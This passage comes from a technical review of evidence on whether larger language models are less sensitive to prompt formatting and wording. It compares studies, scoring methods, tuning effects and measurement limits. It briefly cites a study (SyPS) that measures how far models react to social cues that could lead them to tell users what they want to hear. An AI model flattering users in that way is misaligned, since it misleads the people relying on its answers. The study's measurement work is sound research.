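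Among the tuned models, the most powerful in each family was the most stable. These were LLaMA-2-70B-chat, BLOOMz-176B and the later of two GPT-4 versions. This supports a trend within families for more powerful models to be more stable. BLOOM is a fairly good test of size because its six versions trained on similar amounts of text (350 to 366 billion tokens).

Size alone did not guarantee stability, however. GPT-3 davinci, which has 175 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, remained highly sensitive to phrasing even on simple addition. The clearest contrast in the study is between tuned and untuned models. Zhou and colleagues analyzed the effect of training compute separately from tuning for wrong and avoided answers, but not for stability. The study therefore gives a direction for the effect of size on stability, but not a reliable estimate of how large it is.

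Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of prompt sensitivity and other failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. These anecdotes show that the problem persisted in 2024, but not how common it was.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four formats

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* that "larger models are more robust to template variation", based on GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. They wrote the same prompts as plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. These formats change the layout much more than an extra colon does. In JSON, for example, the instructions become labelled entries inside braces.

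The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst format on four of the tests. In FIND, the model has to work out a program from example inputs and outputs.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19.5 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
| Names in financial texts | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
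| FIND | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 usually has the smaller gap, often by half or more. The 54-point exception occurred because the June version, when given JSON, mostly wrote out its reasoning and stopped without producing a program.

The advantage is less clear for translating code between programming languages. From C# to Java, GPT-3.5's scores spanned 8.7 points, while one GPT-4 version's spanned 15.0 (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which version). From Java to Python, both GPT-4 versions had slightly wider ranges than GPT-3.5.

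He and colleagues also compared individual answers on MMLU. GPT-3.5 gave identical responses in Markdown and JSON to only 16% of questions, while GPT-4's responses matched more than 50% of the time for every pair of formats. The 16% is suspiciously low, because GPT-3.5 got 50% of the questions right in Markdown and 60% in JSON. Even if its successes in the two formats were unrelated, it would choose the correct option in both about 30% of the time. Some responses that chose the same option probably counted as different because the model wrote them differently.

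### Why a new generation is not a clean test of size

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but He and colleagues assume that it had more parameters and more training data than GPT-3.5. The two GPT-4 versions they tested have gaps of 54.3 and 3.7 points on HumanEval. Because versions within one generation differ this much, it is hard to attribute the difference between generations to size.

The GPT models in Zhou and colleagues' study also make it hard to isolate the effect of size. Three of the six tuned models share a published size of 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not confirmed the sizes of the other three. Any improvement across the six could come entirely from better training.

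IPS can differ considerably between model generations even when size hardly changes. It falls from 1.691 in Llama-2-7B-chat to 1.473 in Llama-3-8B-instruct, slightly more than it falls between the 7B and 70B base versions of Llama-2. Newer models aren't always steadier. At 7 billion parameters, IPS rises from 1.368 in Qwen2 to 1.565 in Qwen2.5, three times as much as it falls from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2-72B.

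## Which other studies find no reliable gain from size?

Papers often conflate three doubts about the benefit of size: that large models are still sensitive to prompts, that sensitivity doesn't fall as models grow, and that a model's size is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. One large model that fails under some prompt layouts is enough to show that sensitivity still exists. Showing that it doesn't fall requires testing several sizes from the same family, as in the POSIX experiments. Showing that size is a poor guide requires testing many models from different families. Size could be a poor guide even if sensitivity fell with size in every family, because the differences between families might be larger than that improvement.

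*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, correctly repeats the FormatSpread finding that sensitivity persists in larger models. Frederic Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, is less consistent. Sadrieh writes in one place that instability "does not vanish with scale" and in another makes the much stronger claim that scale leaves prompt sensitivity "largely intact". Both passages cite the same 2024 experiment on reworded requests.

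### The best and worst wording of each request

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama-2-chat and two of Google's Gemma 1.1. They built a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval by taking requests from a condensed version of AlpacaEval and adding ten paraphrases of each, which GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's response was better, so a score of 50% means the two models are equally good.

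| Model | Average score | Worst wording | Best wording | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% | 32.2 points | 11.8 points |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% | 53.7 points | 19.1 points |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 38.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 47.2 points | 16.3 points |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% | 45.5 points | 15.6 points |

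The average score rises with size in both model families, but so does the standard deviation across wordings. For Llama-2, the standard deviation rises from 13.3 points in the smallest model to 15.6 in the largest.

For the 70B model's 45.5-point gap, Cao and colleagues pick the best and worst of the 11 wordings separately for each request, then average over requests. The gap therefore doesn't mean that one style of wording scores 54.9% and another 9.4%. Suppose a model scores 80% on one request with wording A and 20% with wording B, and the reverse on a second request. Both wordings average 50%, so FormatSpread would calculate a spread of zero, but the gap in the table would be 60 points.

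In Sadrieh's results, an average of 54% of the gap between the best and worst template for each question disappeared across 11 test datasets when one template had to serve for the whole dataset. A gap calculated question by question may therefore be about twice as large as the corresponding spread. Picking the best and worst wording for each request also adds any noise in the judge's scores to the gap. Like spread, the gap grows with the number of wordings, and for Llama-2-70B-chat it rose from 16.3 points with two wordings to 33.6 with five.

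The rise in the standard deviation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a low average limits the standard deviation, much as it limits PSS. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$, the standard deviation cannot exceed

$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

which is 0.40 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.45 for the 70B version. The measured values are about 34% of this limit for both models, so a fair reading is that sensitivity hardly changed between them. In Gemma, the share rises from 33% to 41%, which looks more like a real increase. Neither family shows a gain from size.

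The larger Llama-2 model was still the better choice for a user worried about unlucky wording, since its worst wordings scored higher on average than the 7B model's.

Larger models also tended to fail on different wordings than smaller ones, so a wording that works badly on a small model is only weak evidence that it will work badly on a large one. The worst wording for Gemma 2B was also the worst for Gemma 7B on 13% of requests, compared with 9% expected by chance. All three Llama-2 models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

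### Separators and option labels

Su and colleagues changed only the character between solved examples, testing 30 separators. On one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, accuracy varied by 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and by 29.1 points for the 8B version. The larger model did better overall on all three benchmarks, but its accuracy was no steadier. This is direct evidence against a gain from size, though it comes from only two models in one family.

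GPT-4o had an even larger spread on MMLU, at 45.6 points, from 33.0% with a question mark between the examples to 78.6% with "@". Its average was 69.3% and its standard deviation 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most of the other separators must have left accuracy fairly close to the average, and few people would put a question mark between examples. The result shows that a leading model of 2024 could still fail badly because of one character, but it doesn't show how the model's size affected this.

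Models that answer questions about images give mixed results. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* compares two model sizes from each of three families on V\*Bench, a test of small details in high-resolution images. The researchers combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating the label and three separators between options into 48 formats. They also rotated the options so that each appeared in every position.

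| Model | Average accuracy | Worst format | Best format | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1% | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7% | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 points |

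The 32B Qwen model's scores varied much less across formats than the 7B model's. In the paper's text, the range falls from 7.1 to 2.6 points. The 7.1 figure doesn't match the 7B model's best and worst scores, but the range shrinks by more than half whether it is taken from the text or from those scores. The 7B model beat the 32B model with 7 of the 48 formats.

Gemma 3's range rises with size, from 3.9 to 5.9 points, but this is poor evidence that size made it more sensitive, because the 4B model scored barely above chance. Rotating the options turns the 192 questions into 596 versions, with one version of a question for each of its options. A guesser would get one version of each question right on average, or about 192 out of 596 (32%). The 4B model averaged 34.4%, so its score had little room to fall.

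GPT-5.2 mini was ten points more accurate than nano but no steadier, although their sizes are unknown.

The same study suggests one reason adding parameters might not help. When an option label is written as "(A)", some tokenizers merge the bracket and the letter into one token, so the list of options never contains the plain "A" that the model must answer with. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell by an average of 18.3 points under formats where this happened. Developers usually use the same tokenizer for every size in a family, so a larger version would receive the same merged tokens. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the next generation at the same size, gained 0.9 points under such formats, so better training may solve the problem.

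*Promptception* (2025), another study of models that take images, suggests that the benefit of size may level off. A 1B model was highly sensitive to the prompt, while an 8B and a 38B model were about as sensitive as each other. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive than open models of 7 to 38 billion parameters, which the paper attributes to their training to follow instructions strictly. The prompts included positive, neutral and negative ones, so some of the sensitivity may have been appropriate.

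### When single answers become steadier but total scores do not

Sadrieh's own experiments show that size can help by one measure and not by another. Sadrieh trained four base models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B) on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with several templates each. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how closely an answer matched the reference.

On individual questions, scores varied far more between templates in the small models than in the 8B ones. But the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset narrowed with size only in Llama, from 0.287 to 0.217, and widened in Qwen3.

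These results are compatible because changes on individual questions can cancel out. When the same template was used for the whole dataset, 66% of the per-question gap disappeared in Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 41% in the 8B model. The larger model's scores changed less from template to template, but they changed in the same direction more often, so less of the change cancelled out.

These models also differed in how they were trained. Sadrieh trained all the parameters of the small models but used LoRA for the 8B ones, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Some of the 8B models' extra steadiness on individual questions could come from LoRA rather than size.

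### Does size predict sensitivity among small models?

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested whether size predicts sensitivity in ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, including SST-2, in which models classify a sentence as positive or negative, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

The spread covers four of their five prompts, including those that move the instruction or add solved examples. For the reasoning questions, the baseline prompt asks for only the letter of the correct option, and another prompt contains just the question and "The answer is:". They left out the fifth prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, because their marking rule looked for the right letter at the start of the response or of its last line. On ARC-Challenge, five of the models averaged 14.2%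 under this rule, but the same responses averaged 75.5% under a better one.

For each benchmark, Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the rank correlation between model size and spread. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller spread, and +1 would mean that every larger model had a larger spread.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | p-value | Correlation without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
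| SST-2 | +0.261 | 0.47 | +0.12 |
| MNLI | +0.474 | 0.17 | +0.38 |
| AG News | −0.244 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.015 | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.304 | 0.39 | +0.21 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant, and only the one for AG News points towards larger models being steadier. (The last column is a recalculation from the published spreads.)

The clearest contrast is on SST-2, where Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8.4 points and Mistral-7B had one of 50.0. Most of this difference comes from a single prompt that moved the instruction away from the sentence, which lowered Mistral's score by 45.0 points and Phi's by 6.1. On AG News both models had a spread of 37.4 points, and on MMLU-Pro Mistral's spread was smaller, at 1.4 points against Phi's 10.6. So it would be misleading to call either model robust without naming the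 task.

Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. With that many, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about three times in ten, and detecting it four times in five would take around 30 models. The AG News result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.75 to +0.45. Testing five benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

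One model, DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, also affects the correlations. It had the largest spread on every benchmark, reaching 91.6 points on SST-2. It is a reasoning model that normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but Karmakar and Chatterjee limited responses to 32 tokens, so some of its spread may come from prompts under which it reached the limit before giving a letter. Without this model, all five correlations shift towards larger models having smaller spreads, but none becomes significant.

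The evidence for a benefit from size is weaker within model families. The audit includes two sizes each of Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Gemma 3 (1B and 4B) and Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B), which gives 15 comparisons over the five benchmarks. The larger model had the wider spread in ten comparisons and the narrower spread in three, all three with Qwen 2.5. The other two were ties.

This doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the models' size made them more fragile. Moving the instruction lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on SST-2 from 92.3% to 48.8%, which is about chance level. A model that started with lower accuracy would have had less to lose before reaching that level. The differences in size are also small, and results in this range don't show what happens at 70 billion parameters.

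Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that parameter count should not be used as a measure of robustness among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their data support this, since models of similar size differed greatly in robustness and their ranking changed with the benchmark. This conclusion is narrower than a claim that size has no effect.

*SyPS* (2026) found a similar scatter over a wider range of sizes. It measures how much models react to social cues that might lead them to tell users what they want to hear, so its prompts differ in more than format or wording. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, was the least sensitive on average, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. One would expect this if size helped somewhat and differences in training mattered at least as much.

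## Do instruction tuning and examples in the prompt change the effect of size?

Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt can both change the effect of size. In one model series, size made no clear difference until researchers added solved examples to the prompt. The larger models' results then varied less than the smaller models' when the prompt changed. In another series, the larger models' results varied much less at first, but fine-tuning every size on the same task removed a good part of the difference.

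### Solved examples

Zhuo and colleagues tested four Qwen1.5 chat models, with 7, 14, 72 and 110 billion parameters, on their twelve prompts with zero, one, three, five or seven solved examples. Without examples, the four models were about equally sensitive on CommonsenseQA. Adding examples made all four less sensitive, and the first example helped most. With more examples, the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones, and the same happened on ARC-Challenge.

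Higher accuracy can lower PSS, but that doesn't explain the improvement on ARC-Challenge, where examples hardly changed accuracy. Examples probably help by showing the model what form the answer should take, which only three of the twelve prompts specify. Larger models may be better at picking up the pattern. Small models might catch up with a dozen or more examples, but Zhuo and colleagues did not have the computing power to test this.

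Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the first example usually matters most. These are their POSIX values for template changes on MMLU:

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 0.513 | 0.482 | 0.554 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.809 | 0.357 | 0.272 | 0.249 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.222 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.230 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.464 | 1.387 | 1.128 | 1.101 |

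Adding one example to the prompt cut the index by 54% for Llama-2-7B and by 84% for Mistral-7B, and more examples reduced it little further. Mistral-7B-Instruct was the exception. Its index fell by only 5% after the first example, and it is unclear why.

All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether examples help larger models more. But the effect of size was small compared with the effect of adding an example. One example lowered Llama-2-7B's index by 0.61, while the 7B and 13B versions differed by only 0.04 without examples.

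Sclar and colleagues report that large spreads remain however many examples the prompt contains. Their prompts always had at least one example, so they did not measure the step from zero to one, where the other two studies found the largest improvement. The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. For LLaMA-2-70B, the spread barely changed between one example and five. A quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points with one example and at least 31.0 with five, while the largest spread went from 87.6 points to 84.1.

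These results still don't fully agree with ProSA, whose larger models kept gaining from extra examples. The difference in measures could explain this, because a few odd layouts among the 320 could keep the spread wide even if the model had become steadier under all the others. It may also matter that the Qwen1.5 models were chat models and LLaMA-2-70B was a base model, although tuned models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct don't always make good use of examples.

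Even with five examples in the prompt, models don't always answer in the right form. When Sclar and colleagues scored written answers, accuracy tended to be lower when fewer outputs matched any valid option, right or wrong. The correlation between accuracy and the share of matching outputs was 0.70 with one example and 0.76 with five for LLaMA-2-7B, and 0.64 and 0.66 for LLaMA-2-13B. These figures pool 53 tasks, so they may partly reflect differences between tasks rather than between layouts.

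### Base models and their tuned versions

In the POSIX experiments, instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt changes on some tests but not on others. Each cell below gives the sensitivity index for the base model and then for its chat or instruct version.

| Model | Templates, MMLU | Templates, Big-Bench Hard | Paraphrases, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 to 0.809 | 0.729 to 0.989 | 0.252 to 0.660 |
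| Llama-2-13B | 1.16 to 0.858 | 0.851 to 0.972 | 0.225 to 0.592 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.106 to 1.048 | 0.580 to 0.745 | 0.249 to 0.413 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.222 to 1.464 | 0.966 to 0.542 | 0.242 to 0.296 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.672 to 1.499 | 1.029 to 1.304 | 0.281 to 0.633 |

Instruction tuning lowered sensitivity to templates in four of the five models on MMLU, but raised it in four of the five on Big-Bench Hard. It raised sensitivity to paraphrases of Alpaca requests in all five. Sclar and colleagues found that large spreads persisted after tuning. On 20% of their tasks, the spread was at least 9 points in every setting for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

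POSIX rises even when a confident model words an equally good response differently, so the rise on Alpaca doesn't necessarily mean that chat models give worse answers to paraphrased requests.

Only Llama-2 appears at two sizes in both base and chat versions, and tuning had almost the same effect at each size. It lowered the MMLU template index by 28% at 7B and 26% at 13B, and multiplied the Alpaca paraphrase index by 2.6 at both sizes. Size had a much smaller effect on Alpaca paraphrases, with the 13B model about 10% less sensitive than the 7B model in both versions. Comparing the 7B base model with the 13B chat model would therefore wrongly suggest that sensitivity to Alpaca paraphrases more than doubles with size.

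### Tuning on instructions alone

Chatterjee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B only on FLAN, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions, to separate instruction tuning from preference training. Llama-2-7B's template index on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.229, below the chat version's 0.809. Mistral-7B's fell from 1.222 to 0.668, although its instruct version had been more sensitive than the base model. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that FLAN helped because it contains many multiple-choice questions and varied templates.

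The benefit did not extend to other changes. Llama-2-7B's index for spelling errors rose from 0.083 to 0.113 on MMLU and from 0.146 to 0.317 on Alpaca. Its index for paraphrases of MMLU questions barely changed, from 0.160 to 0.163. The model may have learned to ignore only the kind of variation in its training data.

Instruction tuning in general is unlikely to be the cause of the chat model's sensitivity to paraphrased Alpaca requests. The FLAN version scored 0.267 on these requests, close to the base model's 0.252, while the chat version scored 0.660. The remaining possible causes are preference training and the particular instructions that Meta used.

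Tuning on FLAN changed Llama-2-7B's template index on MMLU by a factor of almost five. The largest difference between two sizes of one model on the same test was a factor of 1.9, in OLMo. Differences in tuning could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

### Fine-tuning three sizes on one task

Choi compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after the same round of fine-tuning. Each model judged whether passages answered a search query, and Choi ranked the passages by how much more probable the model made "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". Choi scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of this score across ten paraphrased instructions.

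Each model was then trained on 10,000 query-passage pairs with a single instruction, which was either short or included a detailed definition of relevance. Neither instruction was among the ten used for testing.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
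| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before fine-tuning, the 1.7B model was about seven times as sensitive as the 8B model. After fine-tuning, it was three times as sensitive with the short training instruction and 1.6 times as sensitive with the detailed one, which left the 4B model the least sensitive of the three. Fine-tuning lowered sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the 8B model, the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero with either instruction.

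Fine-tuning the 4B model helped about as much as doubling its size. With the detailed instruction, its average score rose to 0.71, the same as the original 8B model's, and its sensitivity was also close to the 8B model's.

The choice of training instruction had a reliable effect only on the 8B model, which was steadier after training with the short instruction than with the detailed one. After training with the detailed instruction, its score rose under eight of the ten test instructions but fell slightly under a very brief one, from 0.702 to 0.690. The model may have learned to rely on an explicit explanation of relevance, though a drop this small could also be chance. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

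Choi's results also depend on how the model gives its answer. On a second task, matching products to shopping searches, Qwen3-8B first wrote its answers, and fine-tuning raised its sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared label probabilities instead, sensitivity either fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or rose slightly to 0.0138. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels.

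### Training on many phrasings

Choi's models were trained with one instruction, while the four models in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* were mostly trained on several phrasings of each task. The thesis mainly measures how much a question's score varies between templates, counting only questions that the model answers well under at least one template. This avoids a weakness of PSS, which gives a good score to a model that fails every time.

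Sadrieh reports that the 8B models' advantage on this measure held across all the training methods. The best methods reached 0.06 in the small models and less than 0.03 in the large ones. Average scores were only slightly higher in the larger Qwen3 model, so getting more questions right doesn't fully explain its steadiness.

Training still made a considerable difference. When a model learns from several phrasings of the same question at once, the phrasings can push a parameter in opposite directions. This happened for 57% of parameters in Llama 3.2 1B. Sadrieh's methods average only the updates that agree with the dominant direction, which roughly halved the variance in the small models. The reduction was nearly as large as the remaining gap between the best small and large models. The advantage disappeared in the 8B models, possibly because Sadrieh trained them with LoRA.

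According to Sadrieh, 54% of the per-question gap disappears in dataset totals because a template suited some questions but not others. The share that disappeared was above 70% on WiC, a test of word meanings in context, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly throughout.

### Can size take the credit?

A trend among released chat models can't be attributed to size alone, because their tuning may also differ and can have a larger effect. But tuning is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Qin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were less sensitive, and also that sensitivity fell nearly as much with size in the base versions of Llama-2, which had no instruction tuning, as in the chat versions.

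Choi and Sadrieh each partly separate the effect of size from that of training. Choi used the same data and training method for every size, but started from models that already had instruction tuning. Sadrieh started from base models, but trained the small and large ones by different methods. Choi found the larger models steadier before fine-tuning, and Sadrieh found them steadier on individual questions after fine-tuning. It is therefore reasonable to credit size with part of the trend up to 8 billion parameters, although Choi's results suggest that this part shrinks with further training on the task. Measuring the effect of size properly would require training base models of several sizes in the same way.

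## Why do the studies disagree?

The studies scored answers differently, changed different parts of the prompt and tested different models. Any of these differences could explain why they disagree about how model size affects prompt sensitivity. Differences in accuracy between small and large models could also matter. The table lists the main studies that compared several sizes.

| Study | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Change | Measure and scoring | Result as size grows |
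|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | LLaMA-2: 7, 13, 70 | Format | Spread, probability ranking | Sensitivity remains, trend unclear |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | OLMo: 1, 7; Llama-2: 7, 13 | Format, wording and spelling, separately | POSIX, from response probabilities | Rises in OLMo, mixed in Llama-2 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Llama 3: 8, 70; Qwen1.5: 7, 14, 72; InternLM2: 7, 20 | Both together | PSS, marked answers | Falls in Llama 3, flat in Qwen1.5 |
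| Qin and colleagues | Six series, 0.5 to 72 | Mostly format | IPS, from the log-odds of the right option | Falls |
| Seleznyov and colleagues | Three families, 1 to 9 | Format | Standard deviation, two scoring rules | Falls under probability ranking only |
| Zhou and colleagues | LLaMA, BLOOM and GPT, up to 176 where known | Both together | Stability adjusted for accuracy, marked answers | Falls, alongside tuning |
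| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2: 7, 13, 70; Gemma 1.1: 2, 7 | Wording | Standard deviation of grades from a GPT-4 judge | Flat in Llama-2, rises in Gemma |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1: 8, 70 | Format | Range of accuracy | No fall |
| Choi | Qwen3: 1.7, 4, 8 | Wording | Standard deviation, label probabilities | Falls before fine-tuning |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Ten models, 1.0 to 7.6 | Wording, order and examples | Spread, matching of written answers | No reliable trend |

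### Strict scoring

The scoring rule alone can double or triple a measured spread. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points across their models under probability ranking, but 12 to 28 points, depending on the model, under exact prefix matching. Changing one element of a layout, such as a space or a separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under prefix matching and in 11% under ranking.

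Much of the extra spread probably comes from responses that match none of the valid options. For Falcon-7B, the share of responses that matched any option, right or wrong, had a correlation of about 0.93 with accuracy, so it accounts for almost 90% of the variation in accuracy across tasks and layouts.

Sclar and colleagues suggest that small models are especially prone to this failure. If so, strict scoring would exaggerate the benefit of size by making small models look more sensitive than they are. But Seleznyov and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Larger models were steadier under probability ranking but no steadier when the written answer had to match exactly.

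Karmakar and Chatterjee provide a more direct test, because they scored the same step-by-step responses to ARC-Challenge questions in two ways. In one, they applied their strict rule about where the right letter must appear. In the other, they added "final answer:" to each response and had the model write one letter.

| Model | Accuracy, strict rule | Accuracy, added letter | Points lost to the strict rule |
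|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 73.2% | 63.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 18.0% | 86.2% | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.8% | 78.6% | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.8% | 76.6% | 63.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4% | 89.6% | 79.2 |

The largest model's score fell the most, mainly because it had the most right answers that could be marked wrong. A strict scoring rule penalises models that write their answers in an unexpected form, whatever their size, so it can hide a size effect or create one.

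### Letting another model mark the answers

Hua and colleagues argue that prompt sensitivity comes largely from crude scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. GPT-4o paraphrased the templates, which also differed in how they labelled the options and asked for the answer. They scored most of the benchmarks both by fixed rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and it judged whether the response matched the reference answer.

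On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers compared the log-likelihoods of the options. Its standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but 12 accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't span more than about 0.025, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

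Log-likelihood scoring did badly here, even though it is close to the probability ranking that Sclar and colleagues used. The templates may explain why. One of them asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". If the evaluator compares the options immediately after that prompt, the model is about to write "I" rather than an option. The FormatSpread prompts avoid some of this problem because they always contain a solved example that shows the expected form.

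A fixed rule can work well if it recognises equivalent answers. On MATH, Hua and colleagues used software that detects when two expressions are equal, and the results were about as stable as with the judge.

The choice of scoring method also affects comparisons between models. In a test of two older models of about the same size, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 14.1 points under the fixed rule to 1.8 with the judge, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct it fell from 3.9 to 1.0. Llama-2 therefore looked almost four times as sensitive as Mistral under the fixed rule, but about twice as sensitive with the judge. The scoring method could also distort comparisons between model sizes. Hua and colleagues did not test that, because their four main open models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the sizes of the three closed ones are unknown.

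Using a judge has limits too:

- **Some sensitivity remains.** On 27% of the questions that human annotators checked across the six benchmarks, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others.
- **Judges can disagree.** When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked its own answers to ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation was 2.0 points. When GPT-4o-mini marked them, it was 0.5. The two judges gave much more similar results for the other six models.
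- **Some answers are hard to mark.** On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, agreement between the judge and the annotators was only 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another about equally often (0.69).
- **The judge has a prompt of its own.** A change in that prompt could alter its verdicts, a problem for which Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a benchmark.

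A judge also accepts answers with errors that matter in some uses. A program that expects a single letter may fail if it receives a paragraph, even if the paragraph contains the right answer.

Differences in scoring explain much of why the reported spreads vary so widely, but less of why the studies disagree about model size. Cao and colleagues scored answers with a judge and found no gain from larger models, while Qin and colleagues, who also didn't use text matching, found a consistent gain.

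### Higher accuracy leaves less room for PSS

A larger model can have a lower PSS just because it gets more questions right, since accuracy limits how high PSS can be. The limit follows from the score for a single question. If a model answers it correctly under a fraction $q$ of $n$ prompts, $q(1-q)n^2$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs contain one success and one failure, so the score is

$$S = \frac{2n}{n-1}\,q(1-q)$$

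To get PSS, average this over all questions. If $A$ is the average accuracy and $\text{Var}(q)$ is the variance of $q$ between questions, the result is

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{2n}{n-1}\Big[A(1-A) - \text{Var}(q)\Big]$$

A variance can't be negative, so PSS is highest when $\text{Var}(q)=0$. With 12 prompts, the limits are:

| Average accuracy | Highest possible PSS |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
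| 70% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

Any model with an accuracy above about 95.2% therefore stays below 0.1, the threshold Zhuo and colleagues use for high robustness, no matter how its errors depend on the prompt.

Accuracy still affects PSS when PSS is below its limit. A small model with 60% accuracy has a PSS of 0.10 at one fifth of its limit. A larger model with 90% accuracy, also at one fifth of its limit, has a PSS of 0.04. A researcher who looked only at PSS would conclude that sensitivity had fallen by more than half.

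This could explain some of the apparent gains on easy tests, but not every gain from size. Zhou and colleagues adjusted for accuracy and still found that the most powerful tuned model in each family was the most stable.

Very weak models can look steady too. On a four-option test with enough questions, a model that guesses at random, afresh for each prompt, has a spread near zero, although its PSS is about 0.38. Larger models can therefore appear more sensitive to prompts when a small model near chance is compared with a larger one that has learned part of the task, especially if sensitivity is measured by spread. The trend can reverse if that larger model is instead compared with an even larger one that gets nearly everything right.

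### Better answers and steadier answers in 132,000 prompts

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a link between quality and stability that they call a "scaling law". The name is misleading here because they compared instructions rather than model sizes. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. One model, Qwen-plus, answered all of them, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

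For each instruction, they calculated the average grade $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over its 11 versions. The best-fitting line was

$$\mu = 93.60 - 1.083\,\sigma$$

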